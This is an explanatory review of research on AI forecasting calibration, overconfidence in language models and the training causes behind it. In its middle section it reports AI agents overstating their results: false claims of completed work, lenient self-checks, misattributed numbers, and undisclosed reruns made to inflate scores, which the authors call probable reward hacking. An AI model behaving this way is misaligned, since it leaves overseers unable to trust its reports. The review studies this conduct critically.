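- Agents trusted an unofficial report over a newer official statement. With only the archive, no model gave more than a 40% chance that India's space agency would launch its uncrewed Gaganyaan G1 mission by 15 September. With web search, four models gave between 50% and 75%. Two of them cited a launch window relayed on social media, although the head of the programme had more recently pointed to the end of 2026 or later. The launch did not happen in time.
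- Agents followed a public consensus that proved wrong. They gave a 72% to 99% chance that Disney's live-action *Moana* would take more than $56.6 million in its opening weekend. It took $43.1 million, less than every published forecast. Some models had found pessimistic forecasts but treated them as remote possibilities.
- Agents applied correct evidence to the wrong case. Asked whether the US Mint would release a coin with Donald Trump's likeness by 15 September, they found that a gold coin would take months to produce and applied that timeline to every Trump coin. They missed a $1 coin that the Mint released on a fast track.

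These eight traces are examples and cannot show how common each error is. With both sources, the models' average Brier score was worse than 0.25 on 87 of the 287 questions, or 30%. That rate alone doesn't show poor calibration, because a perfectly calibrated forecaster who always gave the likelier side 70% would also score worse than 0.25 on 30% of questions. A 72% forecast for *Moana* may have been reasonable on the evidence, while 99% is much harder to defend. The coin forecasts rested on a mistake that a careful reader could have caught before the outcome was known.

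### Is overconfidence the usual error?

In December 2025, Nel reported the results of KalshiBench, a benchmark that gave five models 300 questions from the prediction market Kalshi, all of which resolved after 1 October that year. The models saw only the question and its resolution rules. Nel found that all five were overconfident, even though the prompt told them to be calibrated. Their expected calibration errors ranged from 0.120 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 0.395 for GPT-5.2.

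Most of those ECEs are probably too high, because the calculation seems to have counted answers such as "No, 90%" as a 90% chance of Yes. The models were supposed to answer yes or no and then give the probability of Yes, but GPT-5.2 must often have answered "No" and then given its confidence in that answer. It gave a probability below 50% on only one of 300 questions. Only 40% of the questions resolved Yes, so if it had favoured Yes on the other 299, about 40% of its answers would have been right, but 65% were. The results for the other models, except Claude Opus 4.5, show signs of the same problem.

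A safer check compares each model's average confidence in its answer with the share of its answers that were right:

| Model | Average confidence | Answers right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73.8% | 69.3% | 4.5 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 73.7% | 64.3% | 9.4 points |
| Kimi-K2 | 79.4% | 67.1% | 12.3 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 80.1% | 65.3% | 14.8 points |
| Qwen3-235B | 81.7% | 65.7% | 16.0 points |

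All five models still look overconfident, though less so. Claude Opus 4.5's average gap is less than two standard errors, but its extreme forecasts were clearly too extreme. Events it gave less than a 10% chance happened 19% of the time, and events it gave more than a 90% chance happened 70% of the time.

These data do not support Nel's claim that extended reasoning harms calibration. Nel also drew this conclusion from the fact that GPT-5.2 reasoned at the greatest length and had the worst ECE, but the models compared come from different companies, and GPT-5.2's ECE is the most doubtful of the five.

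*LLM-SoccerArena* (Schröder, Schweisthal and colleagues, 2026) found no consistent bias in either direction. In the study, seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, forecast the chances of a home win, a draw and an away win in all 104 matches of the 2026 football World Cup, and the system recorded every forecast before kickoff. The probabilities given the day before a match broadly matched how often the outcomes happened, although they were off in some ranges.

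The researchers measured the calibration of the seven models' average probabilities. Averaging can hide opposite errors, but it probably hid little here because the models' forecasts were very similar, with an average correlation of 0.94. Good calibration may also be unusually easy in football, because models can draw on long records of results and on published odds. With web access, the models mentioned betting markets or odds in their explanations 60 percentage points more often. The best model's Brier score was 0.497 and the bookmakers' was 0.498, while giving each of the three possible results a one-third chance scores 0.667.

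The football models were newer than Nel's, half of their forecasts used web access, and the subject was different. Any of these differences could explain why the overconfidence did not reappear.

### Accuracy compared with people

ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters on two kinds of question. Dataset questions come from regularly updated series such as stock prices, and market questions come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters in accuracy. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, searches for recent information and combines several models' forecasts. It was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on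 market questions.

The institute tested whether Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate and got a p-value of 0.41, so the data gave little reason to reject equality. This does not prove equality, because a test can miss a real difference when the estimates are uncertain. The institute said that the confidence intervals overlapped substantially and that the results fitted parity better than AI superiority.

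Metaculus runs a more direct contest, FutureEval, in which a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots answer the same new questions. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the professionals' lead in each season:

| Season | Professionals' lead, in points per question |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | 11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | 17.7 |
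| Second quarter of 2025 | 20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | 1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | 0.26 |

A 20-point lead means roughly that the professionals gave the eventual outcome a 61% chance when the bots gave it 50%. With a 0.26-point lead, they would have given it 50.1%. Neither 2026 lead was statistically significant, nor was the change between them.

The result applies only to the best bots. In the summer season, a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points. Four of the ten professionals also beat every individual bot, down from nine in spring.

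In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) says he now thinks language models are close to the best human forecasters on social and political questions. A year earlier, he had written that they could not compete. He works with Preseen, a company that builds AI forecasters.

### Why equal accuracy does not establish calibration

Suppose two teams forecast whether each of 100 projects will succeed, and 80 do. Team A gives every project a 90% chance and Team B gives every project 70%. Their Brier scores are:

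Team A: 0.8 × 0.1² + 0.2 × 0.9² = 0.17

Team B: 0.8 × 0.3² + 0.2 × 0.7² = 0.17

The teams are equally accurate, but A is overconfident by 10 points and B is underconfident by 10 points. A client who insures any project with more than a 15% chance of failure would insure none of them on A's advice and all of them on B's. Because the true failure rate is 20%, B's advice is better for this client, but A's would be better for a client with a 25% threshold.

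A similar effect could explain the close result in spring. The professionals did better than the bots on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. A team that makes more extreme forecasts will often win many questions narrowly and lose a few heavily, whether or not its record justifies the extremes. Only a separate calibration analysis of both teams could settle this. The Forecasting Research Institute's announcement does not include one for its systems or its superforecasters.

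### Leaked outcomes in backtests

In a backtest, an agent may find or remember the answer. Wang and colleagues took several precautions against this. The best model scored only 55.0 without search, which suggests that the models had not learned the outcomes in training. To screen web pages, they had a language model judge whether each page contained later information, without showing it the question or the answer. It withheld 16% of about 300,000 pages. When it reviewed 3,087 pages again with more effort, it found 14 that it should have withheld.

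The archive provides stronger evidence because a page saved before 1 July cannot report what happened afterwards. Searching the archive alone produced about four-fifths of the accuracy gain from using both sources, so leaked outcomes cannot explain most of the improvement.

Outcomes can also leak through the choice of questions. The agents that wrote FABench's first questions on geopolitics, sports, culture, health and weather could search the open web, and some wrote questions when the outcome was already visible. They might have favoured events that turned out surprisingly. Other backtests have had worse problems. Wang and colleagues note that over 40% of the questions selected for the OpenForesight training set contained the answer before editing. Another backtest, Hindcast, kept only markets where earlier Reddit posts strongly supported the side that won.

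Leakage can hide overconfidence. Suppose that, without leakage, events a model puts at 90% happen 70% of the time. In a leaky backtest, hints about the outcome steer its 90% forecasts towards events that did happen, so perhaps 90% of them come true. The model looks calibrated in the backtest but is overconfident about events that are still open. Live tests such as ForecastBench, FutureEval and LLM-SoccerArena avoid this problem because nobody knows the outcome at the time of the forecast.

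### Copied market prices

Live tests have a different weakness. ForecastBench shows forecasters the market price for each market question, so a system can score well by repeating it. *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment's reply to the parity announcement, points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, but the concern is legitimate.

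*The Copier Line*, by the pseudonymous analyst Dominus (2026), uses the benchmark's public data to compare entries' forecasts with the prices they had seen. Of 527 entries with enough resolved questions, 442 did significantly worse than the price. None did significantly better once the analysis allowed for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. Other people had singled these two out before the analysis, so it is reasonable to test them separately, and both beat the price when tested that way.

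ForecastBench's own simple models scored 51.5 on the Brier Index without the market price and 68.1 with it. Repeating the price would have scored about 70.9. The superforecasters also saw market prices, and one wrote that "the current market price of 36% is about right". Dominus notes that a forecast close to the market price doesn't prove copying, since a system could reach the same number through its own research.

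The source of the number matters even more for calibration. Prediction markets are well calibrated overall, so a system that repeats their prices will be too, even if it cannot judge its own uncertainty. Its record would be little evidence of how well it would forecast a company's private question, for which no market exists.

FABench blocked prediction-market sites to test how well models forecast without seeing the market price. On 54 questions that matched a Polymarket contract, six of the eight models scored between 1.8 points below and 2.7 points above the market when they could search. Without search, all eight scored below it. This suggests that agents can match the market's accuracy through their own research, but the sample is small and many of the markets were thinly traded. Half of the 33 markets that supplied questions directly had no more than about $10,000 in trades.

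Good Judgment also cites a Financial Times backtest on US interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system matched but did not beat the market. According to its explanations, the system relied heavily on market-based trackers. Before the September 2025 decision, superforecasters put the chance of a cut at 100%, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI system was at one point below 90%. The cut happened, but one correct forecast of 100% is no evidence that the superforecasters were better calibrated. If the true chance was 93%, the market had the better forecast and the superforecasters were slightly overconfident.

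### An old human baseline

ForecastBench's human forecasts come from 39 superforecasters who answered once, in July 2024. AI systems have since answered different questions, and the institute adjusts the scores for difficulty. It acknowledges that this extrapolation becomes less reliable with time. Good Judgment also objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and updated little, whereas they normally discuss questions in teams and revise their forecasts.

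A commenter on an earlier post, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future*, argued that the post was unfair to AI because it compared a single model with the median forecast of a crowd, which is usually more accurate than any one member's. This objection applies less to Cassi's system, which combines several models.

The published scores can also mislead. The superforecasters' market score fell by 4.7 points between April and August 2026, although their forecasts had not changed. Dominus traced the fall to how the index rescales scores as the pool of questions becomes harder. He also checked whether the superforecasters had answered an unusually favourable mix of questions, but correcting for the mix made almost no difference.

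FutureEval best answers the complaint about old forecasts, because its professional forecasters answer new questions each season and can see and discuss one another's forecasts. In July, Good Judgment wrote that the professionals had led the bots "by a large margin" in every contest. The two 2026 results no longer support that claim. The Forecasting Research Institute planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, but no results had appeared by early December.

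### Short and easy questions

Good Judgment argues that many of ForecastBench's questions are unlike those its own clients ask. Its examples include whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Historical data can help forecasters a lot with such questions, but a government asking about a new conflict may have few comparable cases.

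Many questions are also nearly settled when forecasters see them. Dominus found that about half of ForecastBench's market questions had prices within 5 percentage points of 0% or 100%. Such questions can make a system look better calibrated than it is on uncertain ones. Suppose a system is perfectly calibrated on 500 nearly settled questions but off by 12 points on 500 uncertain ones. Its overall ECE would be 0.06, or 6 points, but a client who asked only uncertain questions would face an average error of 12 points.

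FABench's questions were harder in this respect, and their deadlines ranged from two days to six months away, with a median of 62 days. That is still short for strategic advice, which often concerns the next several years.

### Differences between topics and time horizons

With both sources, the FABench models averaged 63.2 on health questions, 49.8 on weather and 49.1 on culture. The two scores below 50 hint at miscalibration, because a calibrated forecaster should on average do at least as well as someone who always says 50%. But there were only 13 weather questions and 16 culture questions, so bad luck could also explain the low scores.

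Search helped most on technology and culture questions and slightly lowered accuracy on geopolitics. Wang and colleagues suggest that news about open conflicts is largely commentary and competing predictions, so reading more of it may not help. Technology and culture questions often depend on whether a planned release goes ahead, and a company's page may give the answer.

These are differences in accuracy. Measuring calibration by topic would take far more questions, since a perfectly calibrated forecaster could easily get an ECE of about 0.3 on 13 questions sorted into ten bins. Results by topic can also mislead. Claude Opus 4.5 picked the right side on only four of Nel's 11 cryptocurrency questions, yet its Brier score was 0.240, slightly better than always saying 50%, because most of its errors were on questions where it was unsure.

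There is even less evidence on how calibration changes with the time horizon. Nel's questions all resolved within 46 days, FABench's ECE pools short and long deadlines, and Schröder and colleagues measured calibration only for forecasts made a day before each match. They also compared accuracy at different times, and found that the Brier score for models with web access improved by just 0.005 from the start of a tournament stage to the day before the match, and by another 0.002 by two hours before kickoff.

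## Do AI systems overstate their own abilities and results?

Someone who gives an AI agent a task needs to know how likely it is to succeed and, afterwards, whether its report is accurate. Recent tests found large overstatements of both the chance of success and the results. However, the newest models misreported their work much less often, and in one study the agents reported their failures honestly.

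### Predicting success on open conjectures

Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a field that uses differential equations to study curved shapes. Half were to be obscure and half fairly well known. The model had to choose conjectures it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of resolving in one or two focused sessions, and give a probability for each. Over the next three weeks, models from the same family tried to prove or disprove them, using the research literature, numerical computation and parallel agents that reviewed one another's work.

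The researchers excluded 13 conjectures. Eight already had a solution when the model gave its forecasts, and five had faulty wording. The model had exploited the faulty wording in two of those five. For example, it refuted one by setting a parameter to zero, which made the central equation true in every case. The refutation was correct, but it did not answer the question mathematicians had meant to ask.

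On the other 87, the model's average stated chance of success was 61.7%, which implies about 54 solutions. It solved nine, or 10.3%.

| Stated chance | Problems | Average stated chance | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 2 (5%) |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 1 (5%) |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 3 (18%) |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 3 (38%) |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90% | 0 |

The model's forecasts had a Brier score of 0.351, which is worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by always saying 50%, or the 0.093 by always saying 10%. According to Khaitan and colleagues, the model repeatedly treated a plausible reduction as a full proof. It showed that a conjecture followed from some smaller claim, but then failed to prove the smaller claim. Its one 90% forecast failed this way.

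Because the model chose the problems, the study cannot show how overconfident the model is about mathematics in general. A model that picks the conjectures it considers most solvable will tend to pick ones whose chances it has overestimated, another case of the optimizer's curse. But mathematicians who ask a model where to direct its efforts will run into the same effect.

### How a bad probability can still give a useful ranking

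The forecasts ranked the problems fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.714. Dividing each forecast by six would not change the ranking, but it would lower the average forecast to about 10% and improve the Brier score from 0.351 to 0.090.

The model solved four of the 17 problems (24%) that it gave itself at least a 75% chance of solving, and five of the other 70 (7%). Suppose each attempt costs £1,000 and each solution is worth £5,000. By the model's forecasts, every attempt has an expected return of at least £2,500, so all 87 look worthwhile. Attempting them all would cost £87,000 and return £45,000. Attempting only the top 17 would cost £17,000 and return £20,000, but a research group that had only the ranking would not know to stop there.

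The ranking could also be due to luck. The nine solutions came from about six separate arguments, since one argument solved two related problems and another solved three. When Khaitan and colleagues accounted for such links, on a slightly larger set of 92 problems, the 95% interval for AUROC ran from 0.41 to 0.91, which includes the 0.5 expected from guessing. They also don't report how much effort the agents spent on each problem. If the agents worked harder on the conjectures with high forecasts, the forecasts would have been partly self-fulfilling. A fairer test would set the same budget for every problem in advance.

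### Integrity checks on 135 papers

Reports of finished work are easier to check than forecasts when the agent's code and logs are available. In *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), ten scientists, most of them linked to US national laboratories, proposed 15 unpublished follow-ups to their own papers. The subjects included plasma physics, quantum computing and materials science. Nine agents each attempted all 15 follow-ups and wrote them up, producing 135 papers. The agents had the original code and data, substantial computing power and no time limit. Their instructions included rules of conduct, such as a requirement that every number in the paper trace to a log.

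GPT-6 Astra graded each submission four times, and 114 of the 135 failed the integrity check. In 90 of them the paper did not match the code, in 85 the reported numbers contradicted the recorded evidence, and in 68 the agent falsely claimed to have completed some of the work. Many had more than one of these faults.

| Agent | Papers that passed, of 15 | Integrity criteria met | Papers with false claims of completed work |
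|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 98% | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 89% | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 90% | 2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 67% | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 65% | 9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0 | 65% | 9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 | 60% | 11 |
| Kimi K3 | 0 | 57% | 12 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0 | 54% | 11 |

Successive models differ greatly. Claude Opus 5 made false claims of completed work in 11 papers, and Claude Opus 5.5 did so in two.

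The pass mark was strict, because a paper that missed one criterion failed. If meeting 90% of the criteria had been enough, GPT-6 Astra would have passed 13 times, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 nine times each. The other six agents would still never have passed.

The verdicts also depend on the judge, which was the same model as the best-scoring agent. *Beyond fabrication* regraded 30 of the submissions with Claude Opus 5.5. The new judge ranked OpenAI's, Anthropic's and the open-weight agents in the same order but passed twice as many submissions, so the overall failure rate of 84% is approximate.

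Some false claims of completion came from a faulty check. Claude Fable 5 planned to test four types of mathematical function at two settings, but left one setting out of the script that launched the experiments. It then built its completion check from the script's list instead of the original plan. The check showed 41 of 41 runs complete, although four planned runs had never started. Lee and colleagues read the records of 64 runs and found similarly lenient self-checking in 58.

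### Invented and misattributed numbers

Agents seem to invent results outright less often than they misreport them. Lee and colleagues found only two submissions in which an agent had typed results into the code and presented them as computed. *Beyond fabrication* reports that most of the unsupported numbers it examined were misattributed rather than invented. Even a number with no source in the files may be genuine, since the agent could have computed it without saving it.

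Between 87% and 95% of the misattributed numbers passed the obvious check, which is to search the agent's files for the number. For example, one agent reported a result of 0.1000 for one of its methods. That value appeared 24 times in its files, but the best match was a configuration setting, not a result.

The study's own checker also compares the words around the number in the paper with the labels on each matching entry in the files:

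score = shared words / √(words around the number × distinct words in both places)

The checker then repeats the search with ten nearby decoys, which for 0.4583 run from 0.4573 to 0.4593. It certifies a number only if the number scores at least 0.12 and scores higher than all ten decoys. The comparison with decoys guards against false matches in files full of similar numbers with similar labels. The 0.1000 scored 0.11, so the checker did not certify it.

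Human annotators, who did not know the checker's verdicts, could trace 78 of the 85 numbers it had certified. But the checker certified only about 23% of the results, and in a held-out sample the annotators could also trace 57% of the numbers it had not certified. A failed check is therefore a reason to look further, not evidence that a claim is false. A language model given the same evidence accepted more of the genuine numbers, but also about three times as many misattributed ones.

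### Selective reporting

A report can mislead even when every number in it is genuine and correctly labelled. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI in which Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips to invent a better technique for the later stages of training a language model. The test compared their techniques with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent method developed by humans that neither model had seen. GPT-5.6 Sol's technique achieved 15% of SDPO's gain after an adjustment for slower training, and Claude Fable 5's did not improve performance.

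Both models reported more than that. When they stopped making progress, they reran nearly identical training runs, which made a high score by chance more likely. Claude Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model being trained. It mentioned them in its write-up only in passing and only for some of the measures. GPT-5.6 Sol did not mention its reruns.

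Tracing each score to its log would not reveal this, because every score came from a real run. A reader also needs to know how many runs the agent made and their average score.

### Inflated importance

Both agents in Epoch AI's test also exaggerated how new and useful their methods were. They described in detail mechanisms that had little effect, and barely acknowledged earlier work that their own reasoning showed they had drawn on. The write-ups were misleading because of what they left out, though Owen and Bye note that nothing in them was directly untrue.

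Two newer models, whose training data probably included the SDPO paper, made similar omissions. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score with a method derived from a partial reimplementation of SDPO. It never mentioned SDPO in its write-up, although it had searched the starting code for that name. Claude Fable 5.1 presented one change as its main novelty, but it contributed little to the model's score.

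Older models showed the same tendency. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four attempts to produce machine-learning papers with little human help, using Gemini 2.5 Pro for planning and evaluation and Claude models from 2025 for experiments and writing. Three attempts failed. The fourth produced a paper accepted at Agents4Science 2025, a conference that required AI systems as first authors and accepted 48 of 254 valid submissions. People and the AI edited that paper together to tone down overoptimistic claims.

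Trehan and Chopra identify six recurring problems, one of which is that AI agents declare success despite obvious failures. In one failed attempt, training hit technical limits after 1% of the steps. The agent replaced the planned method with a simpler one, which it called "vastly more efficient and aligned with cutting edge ML research". The paper covers four attempts, which are too few to show how often this happens.

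### Agents that reported their failures

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, found much more honest reporting. They gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and extra computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' results as they would conference submissions and rejected both, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1.

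Kirgis and colleagues read the agents' logs and code and found no significant sign of hidden or misrepresented experiments, though seven of 11 collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to cherry-pick results. Both agents started with more marketable claims and dropped them when the evidence contradicted them. One ran a comparison with a rival method that overturned its headline finding. The other saw a result that briefly seemed to reverse its negative conclusion, checked the statistics and found an error.

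The main agents delegated work to subagents, and the researchers found five cases in which a subagent invented or misrepresented results. The main agents had been told to double-check this work and caught all five, so none reached the final papers.

The agents were still not fully calibrated about their work. One tested a handful of possible warning signals inside a model, found that none worked and concluded that no such signal existed. The human reviewer called this "a huge leap". A negative conclusion is also an overclaim if it goes beyond what the experiments support. The agents also reviewed their own papers too leniently, mostly giving "weak reject" to papers that the experts rejected outright, although none of the 15 rounds of self-review recommended acceptance.

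Claude Opus 4.8 looks much worse in *Into the Unknown*, where none of its 15 papers passed. Part of the difference is that Kirgis and colleagues looked for misrepresentation that made a conclusion more compelling, while Lee and colleagues failed a paper for any mismatch with the code or logs. Two runs are also a small sample, and a careful agent explicitly told to check its subagents may leave fewer errors in the final draft.

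### Which explanations fit the evidence

Poor checking against the record explains many of the false reports, including the misattributed numbers and the completion check that Claude Fable 5 built from the wrong list. Trehan and Chopra saw the same problem in their agents, which lost track of earlier decisions and, when writing a paper, relied on recent files instead of the original idea and hypotheses. An agent that writes from a summary or from memory could easily attach a real number to the wrong experiment. However, none of these studies compared agents writing from summaries with agents that had to consult the logs, so this cause is plausible but untested. In *Into the Unknown*, longer runs, which presumably leave more to keep track of, were not clearly worse for the same agent.

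The transcripts from Epoch AI's test show that both models recognised that the reruns would inflate their scores and went ahead anyway, so carelessness does not explain the reruns. This is the best evidence that agents sometimes pursue the appearance of success. Owen and Bye think the behaviour is probably reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing what the score is supposed to measure, but they leave open how much was intentional and how much was due to confusion.

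Overclaiming may depend as much on the task as on the model. GPT-5.6 Sol concealed its reruns when it had to beat a numerical baseline. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of their experiments with the same model, it registered its hypotheses in advance and reported a negative finding. The two tests differed in many other ways, and neither examined what the model's training had rewarded, so they cannot show whether training taught it to conceal reruns.

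There is less evidence that agents overstate their results because they imitate promotional writing. Imitation could explain the exaggerated claims of novelty, since scientists often promote their contributions in their papers, but none of the studies tested this by changing a model's training data. The agents' writing also wasn't always promotional. One expert reviewer in Kirgis and colleagues' study complained that the agent's paper was "dense and heavily hedged".

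The model made its forecasts about the 100 conjectures before it had any results to report, so none of these accounts of misreporting explains them. A gap in the literature may have contributed to the forecasts. Trehan and Chopra quote the mathematicians Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke, who found GPT-5 Pro too confident in existing methods when they worked with it on open problems. They were not surprised, because mathematicians rarely publish explanations of why an obvious strategy fails. A model's training papers would therefore contain many reductions that led to a proof and few that failed.

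## Why does training make language models overconfident?

The first stage of training, next-word prediction, rewards calibrated probabilities, at least for words. Later stages mostly reward answers that people prefer or that an automatic check marks as correct, and calibration usually gets worse. Experiments have isolated some of the reasons, but others are only plausible.

### Next-word prediction and log loss

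A model's training loss on each token is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave that token. This is the logarithmic score with its sign reversed, so the model's average loss is lowest when it gives each possible next token its true probability given the preceding text.

Suppose a model gives its favourite continuation 70% in many passages but is right in only 60% of them. If we treat all other continuations as a single alternative, its average loss is:

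−0.6 ln 0.7 − 0.4 ln 0.3 ≈ 0.696

If it had said 60%, the loss would have been:

−0.6 ln 0.6 − 0.4 ln 0.4 ≈ 0.673

If a model says 70% but is right only 60% of the time, lowering its confidence to 60% is a simple change that training should already have made. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) proved more generally in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* that a model's confidence is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind would reduce its loss. They then assume, without a full proof, that training finds the adjustments that are easy for the model to learn.

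They also tested whether models are calibrated on the meaning of an answer rather than its exact wording, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as the same answer. They collected 50 answers to each question, grouped them by meaning, and used the level of agreement to measure confidence. Nearly all base models, which have had only the first stage of training, were well calibrated on trivia and maths when they answered in a word or a sentence. This was true even of models with a billion parameters or fewer.

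### Calibrated about text, not about the world

Log loss measures how well a model predicts text, whether or not the text is true. If a mistake is common in the training text, the model must give it a high probability to achieve a low loss.

Because a written percentage is also text, log loss encourages a model to write "90%" as often as people would in the same context, which may have little to do with how often the model is right. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured the probabilities that base models assigned to the four options in a multiple-choice exam, expected calibration error (ECE) averaged 0.06. When they asked the same models to state a percentage for each option, ECE averaged 0.39. The stated percentages were therefore badly calibrated before any later training.

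A model with calibrated probabilities can also write false sentences. Suppose it has no information about a woman's birthday and gives each of 365 dates a probability of about 0.3%. Those probabilities are reasonable, but the software that generates text has to pick one date. It might produce "Her birthday is 7 March" without showing how low that date's probability was.

### The Kalai–Vempala theorem

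Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, turned this problem into a lower bound on how often a base model generates falsehoods:

rate of false statements ≥ share of facts seen exactly once − miscalibration − small terms

Suppose a million training documents each contain one arbitrary fact, such as what someone had for lunch last Tuesday, and 200,000 of those facts appear only once. By a standard statistical estimate, about 20% of new documents would contain a fact absent from the training data. A calibrated model must therefore assign about 20% of its probability to statements that were not in its training data. Nothing in that data distinguishes the true ones from the false ones, which vastly outnumber them, so nearly all of that 20% goes to falsehoods.

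The theorem assumes that the training data contain no errors, that each document has at most one arbitrary fact, and that the model writes without a prompt. These assumptions keep the mathematics simple, and relaxing them would often make falsehoods more common. A more important assumption is that no unseen statement is much more likely than the others. If people ate predictable lunches, for example, a model could learn the pattern and often guess correctly.

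The theorem does not explain arithmetic errors, because arithmetic follows rules. It also does not explain invented references to published papers, since most real papers appear in the training data many times.

*Innovation* (2026), a later paper on the same framework, shows how narrowly the framework defines truth. A "fact" is anything that the source of the training documents could contain, so a model trained on Wikipedia would count as hallucinating if it produced a true statement that is absent from Wikipedia.

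Kalai and Vempala themselves reject the idea that hallucination is inevitable, though their paper's title can also suggest it. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extends the bound to models that receive prompts and can say "I don't know", and gives a counterexample to inevitability. A system that answers a fixed set of questions from a database and says "I don't know" to everything else never hallucinates. It is badly calibrated in the theorem's sense, because its output no longer resembles the training text, but this would matter to few users.

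### Calibration before and after later training

The best-known evidence that post-training harms calibration comes from OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which plots the probability GPT-4 gave each option in a multiple-choice exam against how often that option was right. The two matched closely in the base model but not after post-training, which the report says "hurts calibration significantly".

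The same training greatly improved GPT-4's score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. Kalai and Vempala see a trade-off in which later training reduces falsehoods but makes calibration somewhat worse. They add that their theorem describes a different kind of calibration from the kind measured on a multiple-choice exam.

More recent tests of open models separate the effect of the training from that of the chat format. These are Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' ECEs for the probabilities of exam options:

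| Model | Base | Later training, plain prompt | Later training, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Average of six models | 0.062 | 0.193 | 0.220 |

On average, the training added 13 points and the chat format added fewer than 3. The increase from training ranged from about 2 points for the larger Llama model to 32 for the smaller Gemma model, so it probably depends on how each developer trains its models.

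Each comparison starts from the same base model, so it is good evidence that later training as a whole causes the loss of calibration. It does not show which part of that training is responsible, because developers change the data and the training objective together.

Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral 7B. The first was the base model. The second had further training on example answers, which still uses log loss. The third also had direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour the answers that people or other models preferred. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated. This is only one family of models, and an old one, but the result suggests that the problem begins when training stops using log loss.

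All of these tests use questions with fixed answers, so they are weaker evidence about forecasts.

### Why rewards concentrate probability on one answer

Suppose a model's information gives answer A a 60% chance of being right and answer B a 40% chance. The model answers A with probability x and B otherwise. Log loss is lowest when x is 0.6. If training instead gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

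expected reward = 0.6x + 0.4(1 − x) = 0.4 + 0.2x

This is highest when x is 1, so the model should always answer A, which also gives the most correct answers. But a user who judges the model's confidence by its token probabilities, or by how often repeated answers agree, will see near certainty in an answer that is right 60% of the time.

*Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) notes that training for expected reward can, in practice, concentrate most of a model's probability on a single output. This can happen even if nobody prefers confident answers. But this concentration doesn't explain why a model would state a high percentage, because a model that always answers A could still add that it is 60% sure.

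### Why guessing pays on tests

Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage developers from training models to admit ignorance more often. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a probability p of being right averages p points by answering and 0 by abstaining, so guessing never lowers its expected score. For example, a random guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know".

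Their remedy is to deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, where t is a confidence threshold stated in the question. The expected score from answering is then:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Answering pays when this is above zero. Multiplying by 1 − t gives:

p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t

p − pt > t − pt

p > t

The model should therefore answer only when its chance of being right exceeds the threshold. If t is 0.75, a wrong answer costs 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. A model that is 80% sure expects 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points from answering, while one that is 70% sure expects 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 and should abstain. (The paper gives the penalty for this threshold as 2, which appears to be a slip. A penalty of 2 would make answering worthwhile above 67%.)

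OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post announcing the paper, illustrates the problem with two models' results on SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |

o4-mini is slightly more accurate than gpt-5-thinking-mini. But if each correct answer added one point and each wrong answer subtracted one, o4-mini would score −51 per 100 questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini would score −4.

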